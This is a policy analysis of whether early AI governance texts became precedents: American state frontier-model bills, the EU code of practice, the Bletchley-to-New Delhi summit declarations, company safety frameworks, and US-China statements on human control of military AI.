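CSIS compared six state bills, the company pledges made at Seoul in 2024, a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic, and the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them.

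The American bills and the EU's code differ in which companies, models and risks they cover. The American bills focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out with little human involvement. Most also include loss of control over the model. The EU's code also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

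This pattern weakens the case for a transatlantic focal point. Assessing a risk before trying to reduce it is sensible in its own right, so several governments could adopt the practice independently. A precedent's influence should appear in the arbitrary details. These differ between the EU and the American states, though they match closely among the states.

Another explanation for the agreement, from CSIS, is that many of the same people worked on all the texts between 2023 and 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The same few companies commented on nearly every draft, and some of the campaign groups had the same funders. The California Legislature's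 *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists three such groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

This explanation is compatible with Schelling's, since he expected negotiators to carry precedents from one set of talks to the next. But if Bengio recommends the same measure in Sacramento and Brussels because he thinks it works, his opinion is enough to explain why it appears in both places.

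CSIS also doubts that the agreement is a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules through the size of the EU market. It calls Biden's order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier models, and SB 1047 went further than the EU's legislators were ever willing to go. The thresholds support this view, since American lawmakers did not adopt the EU's.

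There is also a reasonable case that the EU's AI Act makes similar laws easier to pass elsewhere. A developer that wants European customers has to obey the Act, and it may find one safety process for the whole world cheaper than two. It then loses little if another government demands the same process, so it has less reason to object. Researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative found in 2025 that companies' published frameworks largely agreed with the EU's code. But the timing weakens this as evidence of the EU's influence, because developers had promised such frameworks at Seoul before the code existed, and the code's drafters could have copied the companies.

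Governments may also imitate the EU directly. The IAPP article *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Korean law as following the EU's act and a Colorado one, because it puts heavier duties on AI in sensitive fields. Korea seems to have taken that design from Europe and its compute threshold from the United States, so a country can evidently follow two precedents when they cover different issues.

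### Terms that did not last

Many early terms did not become defaults. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown duty. Everyone drafting those bills could see SB 1047 and the heavy opposition and veto it drew, so its prominence seems to have made it a warning.

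Later legislation has departed from California's and New York's laws on outside audits, contrary to what the lock-in theory would predict. California's legislators added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote, and New York dropped them in its rewrite. But Illinois made third-party audits mandatory in SB 315, which it had approved by June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to commission one every year. Lawmakers who copied California's definitions evidently felt free to depart from its law on a question they cared about. The FRONTIER Act would also replace the $500 million revenue test, counting a developer as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

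A government that looks to the EU's AI Act as a model now finds that the EU has delayed part of it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Korea kept its own law's starting date, but Yoo (2026) reported that the government would hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year.

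Congress could override the state laws. The June draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, and according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The July bill would override less. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached the floor.

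Overriding the state laws would not necessarily end their influence. The June draft copies their compute threshold, revenue test and figures for catastrophic harm, and the July bill keeps all of these except the revenue test. If Congress passed such a bill and states later wrote new laws around the same figures, SB 53 would, like Biden's order, have supplied terms for later laws after it stopped applying.

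### From states to countries

Early laws can set precedents relatively easily among American states. Their legislators share a language and a legal tradition, and CSIS reports that some of them coordinated their bills directly. The states also regulate the same handful of developers. Unlike countries, they have a reason to agree because Congress can overrule them.

Their record shows that a legislature will abandon terms it has already passed, and that lawmakers can copy an arbitrary figure from an earlier law with little argument. It can't show that governments would adopt an existing rule when a different one might give one of them a commercial or military advantage. The evidence from abroad is thin and mixed, since Korea adopted the American figure and the EU did not. Both are American allies, and neither had much to lose by choosing a different figure.

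Rival governments would also have to believe that the other side was keeping to the shared terms. New York could copy California's definitions without that assurance, because its law would work whether or not California enforced its own.

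## Have summit declarations and company pledges set defaults between states?

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. If any early AI text could serve as a precedent between rivals, the Bletchley declaration is the most likely one.

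In *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, published shortly before the 2024 American election, Brookings gave several reasons to think the process could help countries cooperate. The signatories had focused their discussions on testing models, and had agreed that the companies developing them bear a particular responsibility for safety. They met again in Seoul six months later. Several countries set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, which Brookings called the most concrete result so far. A voluntary process with frequent meetings might also keep up with the technology better than a slower one. But Brookings thought the process somewhat fragile, and noted that governments still had to agree on how much risk was too much.

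Brookings did not mention Schelling, so any link to him is an inference. Part of its argument resembles his idea of preparatory bargains, in which early deals make later ones easier without setting their terms. For the Bletchley Declaration to be a default in his stronger sense, later summits would have had to keep its terms unless someone successfully argued for changing them.

### Four summits, four texts

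| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Developers of frontier models have a strong responsibility to test them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); not China | Ministers name help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Safety institutes will cooperate on research and testing |
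| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India; not the US or UK | No warning of catastrophic harm | No new commitment; praise for the two earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary cooperation only |

The wording on severe risk became more detailed at Seoul and then largely disappeared at Paris. The ministers at Seoul had planned to work out, before the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration.

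As host, the French government wrote a different agenda, so it did not have to win an argument against the Bletchley wording. Summit hosts had the kind of control that Schelling saw in a committee's terms of reference. They also chose the name, which changed from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesman said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Only the British objection implied that the statement fell short of a standard set by the earlier summits. Most of the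 other Bletchley signatories accepted the change from those summits.

All three main powers signed again in New Delhi, but that declaration commits them to little. The Seoul text, the most specific of the four, is the only one China did not sign. Brookings was not certain why, but suggested that Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse rules it saw as centred on the West. So far, governments have gained signatures by making the texts less specific, though four summits are too few to establish a pattern.

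### Meetings, reports and testing bodies

The institutions have lasted better than the declarations' wording. Governments still hold the summits, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027. Yoshua Bengio has chaired a series of international scientific reports on AI safety, with an interim edition for the Seoul summit and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

The testing bodies have also survived, under new names. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on national security and crime. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network that connects such bodies has also dropped "safety" from its name. Both institutes still test frontier models, so the governments wanted to keep that capacity despite changing the names.

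A government can attend a summit, read a report and test models without agreeing on what level of risk is acceptable. That probably helps explain why these activities lasted. It also makes them closer to Schelling's practice bargains than to a precedent that settles the terms of later agreements.

### How a pledge became law

One commitment from this period, the promise to write a safety framework, did become law. Anthropic published the first prominent framework in September 2023. It required stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability.

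The White House had obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies that July, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have employees and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to report on what their models could and could not do. The commitments did not include setting limits on acceptable risk.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework, set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable", and not deploy a model that exceeded them. Brookings judged these commitments less specific overall than the White House ones, but saw in the thresholds "the promise of a globally harmonized approach". The signatories included Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Brookings interpreted Beijing's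 approval of Zhipu.ai's signature as a test of what would happen if leading Chinese companies joined while their government stayed out.

The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to write a framework, define risk tiers and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must still meet the AI Act's duties in some other way. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act then required large developers to publish and follow a framework or face fines.

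In about two years, a practice that one company had chosen for itself became a legal duty in two of the largest American states. But legislators required developers to have thresholds without specifying what those thresholds should be. California also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's RAISE had included a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the provision closest to the Seoul promise not to deploy, but lawmakers deleted it before RAISE took effect.

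Schelling's distinction between limits of kind and limits of degree fits this outcome. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. How much risk is intolerable is a matter of degree, and no amount stands out as the obvious one, so each company has had to set its own limit.

The Seoul pledge never bound a legislature, which is one of the four signs of a focal precedent. But it is weaker evidence for precedent than the compute threshold, because a safety framework is not an arbitrary choice like 10²⁶ FLOP. The pledge may have mattered mainly because it left the companies little ground to object.

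### Did the companies keep their promises?

A promise can guide other people's expectations only if they can see whether it is kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would have to steal to get a copy of a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

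Those figures probably understate what the companies do, since few firms would publish the details of their security. But precedent depends on public evidence, because a rival cannot base its expectations on precautions it never hears about.

The record on the Seoul commitments is similar. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, when the list of signatories had grown to 20. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed these twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate, or said what capability would make it pause development. The test is demanding, and a low score does not mean that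 a company broke its word. But most of the signatories published frameworks that left vague the thresholds that made the Seoul pledge new.

Some of the promises also depend on what competitors do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha welcomes the provision's transparency but says it relaxes commitments. In terms of the two-state game, Anthropic has said in advance that it may stop following the precedent if another developer does.

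Mengesha also cites experiments in which people contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they do not know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each expects less from the others and so gives less. Vague thresholds could have the same effect on AI developers. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and governments would file their plans for particular emergencies. The plans would not have to match, but they would help each party predict how the others would respond.

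### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China are the hardest test of the claim, because each fears giving the other an advantage. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments recorded in their written accounts that the leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This limit is qualitative, so it has no number to dispute, and it is short enough to remember.

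Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the United States and China, under President Trump, agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI. But American and Chinese officials had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The ministry may have meant the first of a new series, but it did not present the talks as a continuation of the earlier ones.

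After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a channel for "SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said the two sides agreed to use the new name. Evidently they could work together without settling which name to use. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

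The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ much more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government carries on its website, reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither military AI nor the incident channel. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

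The account of the military AI agreement comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same answer he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule covers every such decision and so leaves no threshold to dispute, while the second requires both sides to draw the same line somewhere between a single drone and a missile strike. Being "involved" is also a weaker condition than the "control" in the Lima statement, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably involved.

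Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the agreement and that neither side has explained how it would work.

### Did Shenzhen build on Lima?

The subjects discussed, human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 and human involvement in military decisions generally in 2026, can look like a progression. The same two governments were discussing closely related subjects, and at least some of their officials must have known the earlier text.

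But the evidence for a connection is weak. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions the Lima statement. Xi could have repeated its sentence on nuclear weapons with no apparent downside, but Xinhua does not record him doing so. China had also used the phrase about keeping AI under human control before Lima, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and the phrase was widely used by 2026. Roytburg observed that when Xi used it in Washington in September, he echoed almost word for word what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before.

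The United States had already reached the same position independently in the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, which committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. So the Lima statement may have recorded two policies that already agreed, and Shenzhen may have done much the same. Independent agreement explains the public record at least as well as precedent does. Trump's officials would have had little wish to credit Biden, though, so their silence about his statement does not prove that they ignored it. Drafts or negotiators' recollections could settle the matter, but neither government has published any.

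### Life without an agreement

Precedent has most influence over parties that badly need to agree, and neither government has acted as if it does. Two days before the September summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Bessent praised the military agreement but said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

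China has other forums for pursuing its aims. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Roytburg reports that in July China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) describe Beijing as content to keep talking while conceding little. The leaders still met in Shenzhen on the day a new American rule further restricting China's access to AI chips came into force.

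How much each side would lose without an agreement depends on the subject. An incident channel is useless unless somebody answers at the other end, so the two governments have to coordinate, and an established procedure would be worth following. But each government has good reason to keep nuclear weapons under human control whatever the other does, because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

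Precedent may be weakest for conventional military AI. If commanders believe that automated weapons would win a battle that slower human decisions would lose, they will be tempted to use them even when the enemy is holding back. Mutual restraint is then not an equilibrium, and in laboratory experiments, precedents that were not equilibria did not last. Each side would also find it very hard to check whether a person had really taken part in the other's decisions.

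Small agreements could still help by letting each side see the other act in good faith. The September package included a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters (in a report carried by AsiaOne) that China now fulfils its promises "step by step". This sounds like Schelling's exchange in instalments, but Shen was describing a lesson China had learned from dealing with Washington, and holding back the remaining steps also gives Beijing leverage. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could set out how the military agreement would work.
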